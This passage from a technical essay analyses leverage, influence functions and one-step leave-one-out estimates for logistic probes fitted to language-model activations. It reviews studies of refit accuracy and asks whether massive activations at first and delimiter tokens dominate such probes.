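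A direction counts for nearly 1 if its curvature is far above $\lambda$ and for nearly 0 if it is far below. Unlike the separability threshold, this count depends on variance. Ying and colleagues' estimate of effective dimensionality might suggest that about a hundred directions have curvature well above $\lambda$ and the rest have curvature well below it. If so, a probe on their 1,200 statements would have an average leverage of only about 0.08.

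Average leverage can also be high. Zou and colleagues simulated penalized logistic regressions with twice as many features as examples and reported df as a fraction of the number of features. Rescaling df by the number of examples gives an average leverage of 0.69 at $\lambda=0.01$ and 0.05 at $\lambda=10$. Reports of high leverage in a probe are therefore hard to interpret without the value of $\lambda$.

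Silva and Zanella (2022), in *Robust leave-one-out cross-validation for high-dimensional Bayesian models*, studied ridge regression with independent features of equal variance. As the number of features grows with $n$ fixed, all the leverages converge to the same value, so they no longer distinguish the examples. That value is 1 if $\lambda$ stays fixed and lower if $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the dimension. The leverages converge because examples with many independent coordinates have nearly equal norms and are nearly orthogonal, so $XX^\top$ approaches a multiple of the identity. Activations have correlated coordinates and uneven norms, and a logistic probe also has unequal weights $s_i$, so their leverages need not converge in this way.

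### Two activations at right angles

Orthogonal activations make the formulas easy to follow because $M$ is diagonal. Suppose that $\lambda=1$, the probe has no intercept, and all the training activations are at right angles to one another. Example $i$ has label 1 and norm $r$. Only its own term in the sum for $w$ affects its score $z$, so

$$z=r^2(1-p),\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad h=\frac{s\,r^2}{s\,r^2+1}.$$

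For a norm of 1, the first two equations give $z=0.40$ and $s=0.24$, so the leverage is $0.24/1.24=0.19$. For a norm of 10, they give $z=3.36$ and $sr^2=3.25$, so the leverage is $3.25/4.25=0.76$. The table compares the two examples, and each change in it is the length of the change in $w$.

| Norm | Score | Leverage | Length contributed to $w$ | Change on refitting | Influence function | One-step estimate | Cook's distance |
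|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3.36 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.48 |

The longer activation contributes slightly less to $w$ because its residual is only 0.034, against 0.40 for the shorter one. Leverage and Cook's distance both rank the longer activation first, although deleting it changes the weights less than deleting the shorter one. The influence function ranks the two correctly but gives the shorter activation four times the influence, when the true ratio is 1.2.

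The one-step estimate is exact here, and the $n\times n$ form shows why. With $B=(M+\lambda I)^{-1}$, the estimate from the previous section becomes

$$\Delta_i=-\frac{1}{\lambda}(y_i-p_i)\Big[x_i+\sum_{j\ne i}\sqrt{\frac{s_j}{s_i}}\,\frac{B_{ij}}{B_{ii}}\,x_j\Big].$$

The first term in the brackets removes all of example $i$'s own contribution to $w$. The sum approximates how the remaining examples adjust. When the activations are orthogonal, there is no adjustment to approximate. The influence function multiplies the whole expression by $1-h_i$, so it removes only 24 percent of the longer activation's contribution.

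Activations from a network are not exactly orthogonal, but Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, expect examples in high dimensions to be nearly orthogonal, and they turn this into a checkable condition. For a logistic probe, the off-diagonal entries of the hat matrix must be small. Under this condition, they bound the difference between the sum of one-step estimates for removing several examples individually and a single Newton step that removes them all together. The bound gets looser as the largest leverage approaches 1. Because it compares two approximations, it doesn't by itself show that either is close to a refit.

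The orthogonal case also exposes a weakness of leverage under a penalty. Yadlowsky and colleagues estimate an example's score in a refit without it as

$$z_i-\frac{(y_i-p_i)\,x_i^\top H^{-1}x_i}{1-h_i}.$$

For both activations this is exactly zero, which corresponds to a probability of one half. The other examples provide no support for either score, yet the shorter activation's leverage is only 0.19 because the penalty supplies the other 0.81 of the curvature. Low leverage in a penalized probe can therefore mean either that similar examples support an example's score or that the penalty supplies most of the curvature.

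An example whose activation is orthogonal to all the others does not necessarily have a large effect on the probe. With 64 mutually orthogonal activations of norm 1, deleting any one rotates the probe's direction by 7.2 degrees. The probe depends equally on all 64 examples, so no small subset is especially influential.

### The direction as the penalty vanishes

As $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero on separable data, the weights grow without limit. *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, by Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, proves that their direction nevertheless converges to the maximum-margin direction, whose hyperplane is as far as possible from the nearest example.

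The proof compares two unit directions that both separate the classes. The example nearest the first hyperplane is at distance $m_1$ from it, and the example nearest the second is at a smaller distance $m_2$. When both directions are scaled to a large length $t$, an example at distance $m$ has a loss of about $e^{-tm}$. The total loss over the $n$ examples is then at most about $ne^{-tm_1}$ for the first direction and at least about $e^{-tm_2}$ for the second. Once $t$ exceeds $\log n/(m_1-m_2)$, the first direction has the lower loss, even if all the other examples are much further from the second hyperplane than from the first.

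The residuals shrink at the same exponential rates. In the sum for $w$, the share of any example beyond the minimum distance therefore tends to zero. The examples that remain are called support vectors. The maximum-margin solution depends only on them (Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu, 2020, *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*), so deleting any other example leaves the direction unchanged.

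*Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses* (2020) proves that, on separable data, the direction of gradient descent without a penalty converges to the same limit as the penalized solutions do. The distance from that limit shrinks only logarithmically with the number of steps, according to *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017), which also notes that at a fixed positive $\lambda$ the fitted direction is generally not the maximum-margin one. The limit is therefore a reference point for weakly penalized probes, and few real probes will have reached it. Reblitz-Richardson's 50 passes would be a short run even for gradient descent, and these results do not cover the Adam optimizer that she used.

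If a few support vectors fixed the direction, the search for decisive examples would be over. In low dimensions this can happen, but in high dimensions most examples can be support vectors. Hsu and colleagues quote a result of Buhot and Gordon for separable data with isotropic Gaussian features, meaning features that vary equally in every direction. With $\delta=n/d$, the expected fraction of support vectors is about

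$$\frac{0.952}{\delta}\ \text{ for large }\delta,\qquad 1-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\pi}}\;e^{-1/(2\delta)}\ \text{ for small }\delta .$$

For 1,200 examples in 8,192 dimensions, the second formula gives 99 percent. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021) proved in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* that, for the same kind of features, every example becomes a support vector at around $d=2n\log n$. That is about 530 dimensions for 64 examples and about 17,000 for 1,200.

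When every example is a support vector, they all lie at the same distance from the hyperplane, and the maximum-margin solution is the minimum-norm least-squares fit to labels of $+1$ and $-1$. This happens exactly when, for each example $i$, the minimum-norm least-squares fit to the other examples gives $x_i$ a score below 1, where a positive score means that $x_i$ falls on the correct side. In high dimensions the other activations overlap little with $x_i$, so the score tends to be close to zero and nearly any example meets the condition, even one that is not unusual.

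Activations vary much more in some directions than in others. For such data, both papers state their conditions in terms of effective dimensions, such as the total variance divided by the largest variance in any one direction. If the relevant dimension for the 1,200 statements were 100 rather than 8,192, Buhot and Gordon's formula would give about 95 support vectors instead of nearly 1,200. This estimate is crude because the formula assumes isotropic features, but it shows that the number of examples that determine the probe's direction does not depend on the raw dimension alone.

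Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) come closer to the conditions of a real probe in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. They fitted maximum-margin classifiers to frozen features, including 768-dimensional BERT features of movie reviews. Each class's scores on held-out data followed a bell curve. The training scores followed the same curve, except that scores short of the margin had moved up to it. The effect is stronger for the rare class. In a simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 dimensions and 15 percent positives, more than half of the positives were at the margin. In a weakly penalized probe with five positives and 1,750 negatives, most or all of the positives would probably be support vectors, so being one would hardly distinguish one positive from another.

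### What leverage can still rank

As the penalty $\lambda$ approaches 0, logistic leverage distinguishes support vectors from other examples, which least-squares leverage cannot do. This result is derived mathematically rather than found by experiment, and it assumes linearly independent activations and no intercept. Since the Hessian is at least $\lambda I$, an example's leverage cannot exceed $s_i\lVert x_i\rVert^2/\lambda$. For an example beyond the margin, $s_i$ shrinks faster than $\lambda$, so its leverage tends to 0. For a support vector with a positive coefficient in the maximum-margin solution, $s_i$ shrinks slightly more slowly than $\lambda$, and its leverage tends to 1. The effective degrees of freedom therefore tend to the number of such support vectors.

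Leverage approaches 1 slowly as $\lambda$ shrinks. In the orthogonal example, reducing $\lambda$ to 0.0001 raises the leverage of the activation with norm 1 only to 0.88, whereas its least-squares leverage would be 0.9999. At the penalties people use in practice, leverages will usually be spread between 0 and 1.

In this regime, the one-step estimate can miss how other examples partly replace a deleted one. An example well beyond the margin has an $s_j$ near zero, so it contributes almost nothing to the estimated adjustment, but it may become a support vector when the probe is refit.

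When many leverages are close to 1, the ratio $h_i/(1-h_i)$ is easier to read than $h_i$. This ratio equals $s_i\,x_i^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i$, where $H_{(-i)}$ is the Hessian without example $i$, and it has no upper limit. Leverages of 0.99 and 0.999 look alike, but their ratios are 99 and 999, and their correction factors $1/(1-h_i)$ are 100 and 1,000.

Leverage cutoffs from classical regression no longer apply. A rule that flags leverages above twice the average cannot use $k/n$ as the average when the number of coefficients $k$ exceeds $n$. Even with the correct average, $\mathrm{df}/n$, the rule cannot flag any example once that average reaches one half.

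Other warnings fail in the opposite way, flagging so many examples that they cannot pick out the few decisive ones. Silva and Zanella fitted Bayesian linear regressions to gene-expression data from 93 bladder-cancer patients. They used a standard diagnostic that flags a patient when reweighting samples from the full fit cannot reliably approximate the fit without that patient. It flagged 24 percent of the patients when there were half as many genes as patients, 86 percent when the numbers were equal, and 99 percent when there were twice as many genes.

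Within one fitted probe, the higher an example's leverage, the more the influence function still understates the one-step effect of deleting it. Accounting for leverage can therefore change which examples a search finds. Suppose two examples have influence-function estimates of 0.10 and 0.08 and leverages of 0.1 and 0.8. Their one-step estimates are 0.11 and 0.40, so the search should refit the probe without the second example first.

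## How close do the estimates come to actual refits in high dimension?

At a leverage of 0.8, the one-step estimate is five times as large as the influence function's, and only a refit can show which is more accurate. The one-step estimate is more accurate in most refits on features from image, audio and text models, and in most simulations. None of these comparisons uses activations from the middle layers of a generative language model, such as the layer-33 activations that Ying and colleagues probed, so applying the findings to probes on such activations is an extrapolation.

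### One estimate under several names

Kamiar Rahnama Rad and Arian Maleki developed approximate leave-one-out to estimate out-of-sample error with less computation than cross-validation, rather than to find influential examples. The loss of example $i$ at the one-step estimate of the weights without it shows roughly how well the probe would predict that example if it were new. Averaging these losses over all examples estimates the out-of-sample error from a single fit. Newfluence, which Rahnama Rad and Maleki wrote with Zou and colleagues, uses the same one-step weights to estimate how a deletion changes the loss on a new test example.

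Rubinstein and Hopkins extended the estimate to groups of examples. Their rescaled influence function adds up the one-step estimates for the group's members. For more than one example, this sum only approximates a joint Newton step, because each term accounts for the curvature lost by removing its own example but not the curvature lost by removing the others. A joint step requires a new matrix inverse for every group, whereas the sum uses the same inverse for all groups.

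### Refits on frozen features

Rubinstein and Hopkins tested the estimates on logistic regressions with a mild ridge penalty. The features came from a frozen pretrained network for five of their six datasets and were word counts for the sixth, Enron.

| Dataset | Classes | Features | $d$ | $n$ | $d/n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESC-50 | artificial or natural sound | OpenL3, audio | 512 | 1,600 | 0.32 |
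| Cat vs Dog | cat or dog | ResNet-50, image | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| Truck vs Automobile | truck or automobile | ResNet-50, image | 2,048 | 9,600 | 0.21 |
| DogFish | dog or fish | Inception v3, image | 2,048 | 1,800 | 1.14 |
| Enron | spam or legitimate email | word counts | 3,294 | 4,137 | 0.80 |
| IMDB | positive or negative review | BERT, text | 512 | 40,000 | 0.01 |

Only DogFish has more dimensions than examples, and only slightly more. The ratio $d/n$ is about 7 for Ying and colleagues' statements and 32 for Reblitz-Richardson's sentences.

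They removed between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples and refitted on every dataset except IMDB, which they kept for a separate experiment. Following Pang Wei Koh and colleagues' work on groups, they chose some sets at random and others to be hard to predict. The harder sets contained examples with similar values on one feature, the nearest neighbours of a random example, or examples with large estimated influence on the test results. Each selection method produced 40 sets of different sizes. The smallest set from ESC-50 has about two examples and the largest from Cat vs Dog has 480, so the experiment mainly tests group influence.

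For each set, they compared the estimated and actual changes in the total predicted probability of one class and in the total loss, both over a selection of test examples. They made the same comparison for the total loss on the original training set, including the removed examples. They ran the optimizer to a very strict stopping criterion, so an unfinished fit is unlikely to explain the differences.

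On all five datasets and for all three quantities, the rescaled estimates came much closer to the refits than the influence function did, which usually understated the change. The paper reports these results as scatter plots and gives no typical percentage error that could be applied to another dataset. Rubinstein and Hopkins note that the rescaled estimates are imperfect, most visibly on ESC-50. The rescaled estimate also did better in a separate test, in which they added one mislabelled image to the training set.

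Besides understating effects, the influence function failed to rank the sets correctly on Cat vs Dog. The relation between its estimates and the refits differed so much between selection methods that a set with a larger estimate could have a smaller actual effect. The rescaled estimates stayed accurate. Because $d/n$ was only 0.21, the average leverage could not exceed about 0.21, so a low average leverage does not guarantee that the influence function ranks sets correctly.

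### Fewer examples or a weaker penalty

Rubinstein and Hopkins varied $n/d$ on the same task by drawing random subsamples of the IMDB reviews. With far more reviews than dimensions, the two estimates nearly agreed with each other and with the refits. As the number of reviews fell, the influence function became much less accurate. The rescaled estimate lost far less accuracy, although it was visibly off for some subsamples.

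On DogFish, the dataset with more dimensions than examples, the influence function was accurate only when the penalty $\lambda$ was large, whereas the rescaled estimate was accurate at every $\lambda$ tested. A large $\lambda$ keeps the leverages low, so the two estimates agree.

For single deletions, the sample size and the penalty affect the gap between the two estimates only through leverage. Anyone with a fitted probe can therefore compute the gap before refitting, but cannot predict the one-step estimate's remaining error from the leverages.

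### Ranking single examples

Zou and colleagues tested the estimates for single deletions in simulations with twice as many features as examples. They drew independent Gaussian features, sampled labels from a logistic model, and fitted a ridge-penalized logistic regression. They then refitted it without each training example in turn and recorded how each deletion changed the loss on each of 100 new test examples. For each test example, they compared the actual and estimated rankings of the training examples using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and $-1$ if they disagree on every pair.

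| $n$ | $d$ | $\lambda$ | $\tau$, one-step | $\tau$, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.88 |
| 500 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 250 to 1,000 | 500 to 2,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A $\tau$ of 0.88 means that the influence function puts 6 percent of pairs in the wrong order, with every pair given the same weight. Swaps among examples with almost no effect would be harmless, but the same number of swaps near the top could cause the wrong examples to be chosen for refits. The simulations do not distinguish these cases.

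The influence function's $\tau$ did not improve as $n$ and $d$ grew together. Zou and colleagues prove why this happens for Gaussian features and a strongly convex penalty such as ridge. The actual change in a test example's loss is at most about $1/\sqrt n$, ignoring logarithmic factors. The one-step estimate's error is of order $1/n$, so the error typically becomes negligible relative to the change. The influence function's estimate converges to $1-h_i$ times the actual change, and the leverage $h_i$ does not shrink when $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion.

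If every example had the same leverage, influence-function estimates would all be too small by the same factor, so they would still rank the examples correctly. Rubinstein and Hopkins use this to explain why earlier work often found that the estimates correlated well with the effects measured by refitting but were too small.

Unequal leverages can change the ranking, and leverage can be highest for exactly the examples that the rest of the data contradict. Let $g$ be the score that example $i$ would get from a probe fitted without it, and write the ratio $h_i/(1-h_i)$ as $s_iV$, with $V=x_i^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i$. Rearranging Yadlowsky and colleagues' estimate of $g$ gives the example's score in the full fit as

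$$z=g+V(y_i-p_i).$$

Suppose two positive examples both have $V=100$, and without them the probe would give one a score of 2 and the other a score of $-2$. The remaining examples support the first one's label and contradict the second's.

| Score without the example | Fitted probability | Residual | Leverage | Share recovered by the influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (supported) | 0.981 | 0.019 | 0.65 | 35% |
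| −2 (contradicted) | 0.950 | 0.050 | 0.82 | 18% |

The probe fits both labels confidently, so the fitted probabilities barely show that the other examples support one label and contradict the other. If $H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i$ has the same length for both examples, deleting the contradicted example moves the weights 2.6 times as far as deleting the supported one, but the influence function estimates a ratio of 1.3. Suppose a test activation's inner product with $H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i$ is 1.5 times as large for the supported example. Deleting the contradicted example still changes this activation's score 1.7 times as much, but the influence function estimates a larger change from deleting the supported example.

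### How fast the errors shrink

The rates at which these errors shrink are the subject of Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*. They consider unpenalized logistic regression on independent standard Gaussian features and remove $k$ examples. When both $k$ and $d$ are far below $\sqrt n$, the average error of a joint Newton step over random sets is, up to logarithmic factors,

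$$\frac{kd}{n^2},$$

while the average distance between the Newton step and the influence function's estimate is

$$\frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

For a single deletion, the error is $d/n^2$ for the one-step estimate and about $d^{3/2}/n^2$ for the influence function. The deletion effect has length about $\sqrt d/n$, since the activation has length $\sqrt d$ and the curvature grows in proportion to $n$. Dividing by that length gives a relative error of about $\sqrt d/n$ for the one-step estimate and $d/n$ for the influence function. The average leverage of an unpenalized fit is also $d/n$, so the influence function's rate matches the factor $1-h_i$.

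Under the theorem's condition, however, both relative errors are tiny for a single deletion. With 10,000 examples, $d$ has to be far below 100, so $d/n$ is far below one percent. The theorem therefore explains why the one-step Newton estimate is better in a setting where the influence function would usually be good enough. The advantage can also disappear when larger groups are deleted. For the worst set of $k$ examples, the Newton estimate's error is $(k^2+kd)/n^2$, and it differs from the influence function by $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$. If $k$ is well above $d$, both are of order $k^2/n^2$.

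Probe datasets are far too small to meet this condition, which for activations of 8,192 numbers requires $n$ far above 67 million. Rubinstein and Hopkins expect no abrupt change when $k$ or $d$ exceeds $\sqrt n$, and they conjecture that the rates for random sets continue to hold with small changes. Their simulation with 65,536 examples in 512 dimensions supports this a little. There $d$ is twice $\sqrt n$, and the Newton step was still much more accurate than the influence function. But the rates cannot extend unchanged to $d>n$, where an unpenalized logistic regression has no finite minimum.

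The same paper multiplies the sum of one-step estimates by $n/(n-k)$ when $k$ random examples are removed. Their removal shrinks the Hessian of an unpenalized fit to about $(n-k)/n$ of its size, and summing the single-deletion estimates does not account for this shrinkage. On the simulated data and on IMDB reviews with frozen BERT embeddings, the corrected sum was much closer to the refits than the uncorrected sum, and about as close as the joint Newton step. The correction is only about 5 percent when 5 percent of the examples are removed, which is consistent with the good agreement in the 2025 scatter plots. With a strong ridge penalty, the factor would be too large because the $\lambda I$ part of the Hessian does not shrink.

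### A guarantee for a particular deletion

Earlier proofs assumed that the curvature of the loss stays above some positive constant whatever the weights. Unpenalized logistic regression has no such constant, since each $s_j$ falls exponentially as the weights grow. A ridge penalty guarantees one, but the resulting bounds contain a factor of $1/\lambda^3$. Rubinstein and Hopkins calculate that these bounds can grow with $n$ instead of shrinking at the small penalties that give good predictions.

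Their own theorem requires a lower bound on the curvature only near the one-step estimate, where the Newton step ends. Because the curvature changes along the step, the remaining loss can still have a nonzero gradient there, with length at most $c$. Suppose the curvature is at least $m$ everywhere within a distance $r$ of the estimate. Moving outward then raises the slope by at least $m$ per unit of distance, so the loss must be rising beyond a distance of $c/m$. If $c/m$ is less than $r$, the refit lies within $c/m$ of the estimate. The argument does not require Gaussian features.

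The guarantee is very weak in the toy case with one mislabelled example in a hundred. One Newton step takes the length of the probe from 4.55 to 5.51, with $c=0.60$. Beyond this point the curvature falls so quickly that the condition holds only for $r$ above 60, where the penalty of 0.01 supplies almost all the remaining curvature. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the refit lies within 60 of the estimate. The actual distance is 1.7, which is a serious error given that the refit moves the probe by 2.67. When the penalty is small and a deletion greatly changes the residuals of the other examples, neither the formula nor its guarantee can replace a refit.

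### Which examples have large effects

In *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, Cui (2026) studies how deletion effects are distributed over a training set when $n$ and $d$ are large and comparable. Cui assumes independent standard Gaussian features, labels determined by a fixed true direction, and a fit with a ridge penalty. He measures each deletion by $n\lVert w-w_{(-i)}\rVert^2$, which he calls DFBETA, although that name usually refers to the changes in individual coefficients. He shows that the distribution of this quantity over the examples approaches a fixed curve, computable without refits.

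For logistic regression, an approximation in the proof reduces to

$$n\lVert w-w_{(-i)}\rVert^2\approx V_2\,(y_i-p_i)^2 ,$$

where $V_2$ depends on the Hessian but is the same for every example. In this setting the length of a deletion effect is therefore a constant times the size of the residual. Because independent Gaussian features make the activations so alike in norm and isolation, nothing else about an example matters. The quantity $V$ from the two-positives example is also the same for everyone. To get the whole distribution, one draws pairs of scores from a two-dimensional Gaussian, one score from the probe fitted without the example and one from the true direction. The true direction's score determines the label, and solving $z=g+V(y-p)$ gives the residual.

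The influence function would therefore rank the lengths correctly here. Its estimate is proportional to $e/(1+Ve(1-e))$, which always increases with the size of the residual, $e$. In Zou and colleagues' simulations, which also used independent Gaussian features, the misrankings concern the loss on particular test examples, where the overlap between activations matters too.

Cui's simulations had twice as many examples as dimensions. In 4,000 dimensions, the histogram of deletion effects matched the predicted curve well. Most examples had small or moderate effects, and larger effects quickly became rarer. The average effect was largest for examples near the decision boundary, where the probe fitted without them gives a probability of about one half, and it declined with distance from the boundary.

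At a given distance from the boundary, that average combines many small effects with a few large ones, which belong to examples on the wrong side of the boundary. The gap between the two groups widens with distance. Far from the boundary, wrong-side examples are rare, so they barely raise the average, but each has a large residual. Searching only near the boundary would miss them, and the residual is a better guide than distance even in Cui's own setting.

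Cui also looked for this pattern in real data, using images of handwritten digits and chest X-rays. He trained a small neural network on part of each dataset and fitted a logistic regression to the network's features for another 500 images, with 1,000 features for the digits and 2,000 for the X-rays. He then added artificial feature vectors one at a time and measured the change in test error. The map of these changes resembled the Gaussian prediction. This is only loose support, because the experiment added artificial examples instead of deleting real ones and measured changes in test error instead of the weights.

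### Do activations meet the assumptions?

Of these assumptions, equal variance in every direction is the furthest from real activations. On the usual definitions, Ying and colleagues' estimate of effective dimensionality implies that at least one direction has at least about 80 times the average variance. Cui's result does not cover such data. Zou and colleagues allow correlated features but require the largest variance to stay below a fixed multiple of $1/d$ as $d$ grows. A multiple large enough to cover these activations would make their asymptotic result a poor guide at realistic sizes.

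Uneven variance is a bigger problem for Cui's shortcut than for the one-step estimate. An activation that lies mostly along directions with little other data has a longer $H_{(-i)}^{-1}x_i$ than one along a direction with plenty, so deleting two examples with equal residuals can have very different effects. The one-step formula includes this vector explicitly and does not assume a distribution for the features. It still worked well in Rubinstein and Hopkins' refits, where the frozen image and text features were also far from isotropic Gaussian.

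Examples in probe datasets are often not independent, as with Reblitz-Richardson's 64 sentences, which form 32 pairs. When an example has a near-duplicate, the probe fitted without it has still been trained on almost the same activation. This breaks the theories' assumption that the example's score $g$ behaves like the score of a new example. The one-step formula remains valid for a single deletion, but summing it over a set of duplicates is riskier because the removed examples supply curvature in the same directions. The refits after removing nearest neighbours are somewhat reassuring, although neighbouring photographs are probably less alike than two prompts that differ in a single word.

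A finite minimum is the easiest assumption to satisfy, since it takes only a positive ridge penalty and a solver that converges.

The comparisons also omit the angle between the old and new probes, which matters most when someone reads a probe as a direction. They measure only predicted probabilities, losses and distances between weight vectors. If the estimated weight vector lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the refitted one, their directions differ by at most $\arcsin(\epsilon/\lVert w_{(-i)}\rVert)$. Accurate losses don't limit the angle this way, since very different directions can produce similar scores.

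Activation norms also vary much more than those of high-dimensional Gaussian vectors. Cui conjectures an extension in which each example has its own scale. The length of the deletion effect is then proportional to the residual times that scale. With a larger scale, an example also moves its own fitted score further towards its label. This shrinks the residual, so doubling an activation's norm may not double its effect on the probe.

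## Do activations with very large norms control the probe?

The formulas suggest that activations with very large norms usually don't control the probe, even though each activation's term in the sum for $w$ is proportional to its norm, and a few tokens in a prompt can have activations hundreds of times as long as the others. A large norm matters most when the example's label conflicts with the labels of other examples along a direction they share, which isn't the case for most extreme activations in language models.

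Almost all of the extra norm lies in a few coordinates. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) uses the definition from *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024), under which a model has massive activations if its largest coordinate exceeds 100 in absolute value and is at least 1,000 times the median.

### Where the extreme norms come from

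A language model's layers consist of blocks that add their outputs to a running activation. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) traced massive activations in Llama and Qwen models to one or two early blocks. In these blocks, a few output coordinates roughly equal a very large constant times the square of the input's component along one trigger direction. An input aligned with that direction gets huge values in all of these coordinates at once, in nearly fixed proportions. The values persist until blocks near the end of the network cancel them. In Qwen3 8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in layer 7 and disappear in the last two, so the inputs to a probe on the middle layers will include them.

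The first token in a prompt almost always triggers this process. A token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the first one attends only to itself. Attention then applies the same linear map in every prompt, which moves almost any token towards the trigger direction. Sun and colleagues placed every token in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven models. Between 98.4 and 99.9 percent of them produced massive activations there, and most of the rest were rare characters from scripts with little training data. Tokens rarely produced massive activations at later positions.

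Some full stops and newlines attend mainly to themselves in the early layers and reach the trigger direction in the same way, but most delimiters probably do not. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics* (2026) compares boundary tokens with content tokens in the coordinates that carry massive activations. The median magnitude was 0.71 for boundary tokens and 0.73 for content tokens, and the boundary tokens had no separate cluster of high values.

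In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 models on the same 5,000 texts. For some of these models, the table gives the largest coordinate found at a representative location and the median coordinate of the same token.

| Model | Largest coordinate | Median coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B-it | 696,320 | 31.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 | 5.9 |
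| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17,664 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.4 |

Model size does not explain the differences. The peak in Qwen3-32B is 23 times as high as in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Twenty of the 24 models have massive activations by the usual definition, but Qwen3.5-9B does not.

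### The beginning-of-sequence token

Many tokenizers put a special beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before the text. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B only when the input included this token. In Gemma 3 models, they persisted without it but were much smaller. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* reports that adding a BOS token left them at the same positions and in the same coordinates in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, but moved some of them to the BOS token in Mixtral-8x7B.

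How a model was trained may explain these differences. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) trained small models and measured how many attention heads concentrated on the first token, a pattern that often accompanies massive activations. In a model always trained with a BOS token first, removing that token lowered the share of such heads from 91 percent to 0.05 percent. In a model trained without a BOS token, 65 percent of the heads concentrated on whichever token came first. These results concern attention, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

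The BOS token may also explain why two measurements of Llama-3-8B seem to conflict. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), a study of how models represent words and their inflections, reports maximum values of only 30 to 40 for this model, against about 8,000 for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Sun and colleagues found that 99.8 percent of Llama-3-8B's vocabulary produces massive activations at position 0. Llama's tokenizer normally adds a BOS token and Qwen's does not, so a study that measures activations only at words would miss the first position in Llama but sometimes include it in Qwen.

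### Which probe datasets contain them

A dataset that treats every token as an example includes any delimiters with massive activations, as well as the first position of every prompt unless the experimenter removes it. Owen and colleagues also found massive activations on ordinary words, such as "polished" and "cold", in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B, so removing the first position may not remove them all.

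Averaging over tokens dilutes a massive activation without removing it. In *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes*, Kim, Shin and Park (2026) measured a value of 17,536 in one coordinate at the first token in a model they call Qwen-1B. That value would add 877 to the same coordinate of a 20-token prompt's average, but only 44 for a 400-token prompt. If the prompts all have the same length and only the first token has a massive activation, it shifts every average by nearly the same vector, and an unpenalized intercept absorbs the shift. If lengths vary, the averages for shorter prompts shift further along that vector, so the probe's output can depend on prompt length. When one class has shorter prompts, a probe trained to detect a concept could end up partly detecting length.

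*PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) reduced this risk in a comparison of 19 ways to turn a passage into one vector. Most passages were 300 to 500 tokens long, and lengths within matched pairs differed by at most 25 tokens. Averaging over all tokens was among the best methods for logistic probes on three models, so including the first position did not prevent good detection. Using the first token alone was among the worst, as expected when that token cannot attend to the rest of the passage.

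Last-token datasets, such as those in the main experiments of *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026), mostly avoid extreme norms because the last token is rarely also the first. The exceptions are one-token prompts and prompts that end in a delimiter with a massive activation. A mask can also exclude the first position. The probes in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) score and pool only tokens inside a chosen mask, which would exclude the first position if it covered only the model's reply.

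The answer also depends on which vector the probe reads. According to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024), the first token's activation has an unusually large norm, but the key and value vectors that attention computes from it have unusually small norms.

### A longer activation can have lower leverage

The next two results follow from the formulas for a fixed fit, with the probe's weights and the curvature from the other examples held constant while one activation changes.

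Suppose first that the probe has no intercept and the activation lies along the probe direction, so its score $z$ is proportional to its norm. The ratio $h/(1-h)=s\,x^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x$ from the section on high dimensions is then a constant times $p(1-p)z^2$. As the norm grows, the weight $p(1-p)$ eventually shrinks much faster than $z^2$ grows, so the ratio falls.

The effect of deleting a point also depends on its label. The squared one-step estimate of this effect, measured in the curvature of the remaining data, is the same constant times $(y-p)^2z^2$.

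| Score $z$ | $p(1-p)z^2$, for leverage | $(y-p)^2z^2$, label 1 | $(y-p)^2z^2$, label 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.06 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.005 | 15 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.000007 | 64 |

The leverage term peaks at 0.44, near a score of 2.4. At a score of 8, it is a tenth of its value at a score of 1, although the activation is eight times as long. If the label is correct, deleting this long activation would change almost nothing. If the label is wrong, the residual is close to 1, the gradient is nearly as long as the activation, and the estimated effect is the largest in the table. Searching for mislabelled examples by leverage would therefore miss this one.

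If the extra norm is instead perpendicular to the probe direction, the score and $p(1-p)$ stay the same. But $x^\top H_{(-i)}^{-1}x$ grows with the square of the norm, so leverage rises towards 1.

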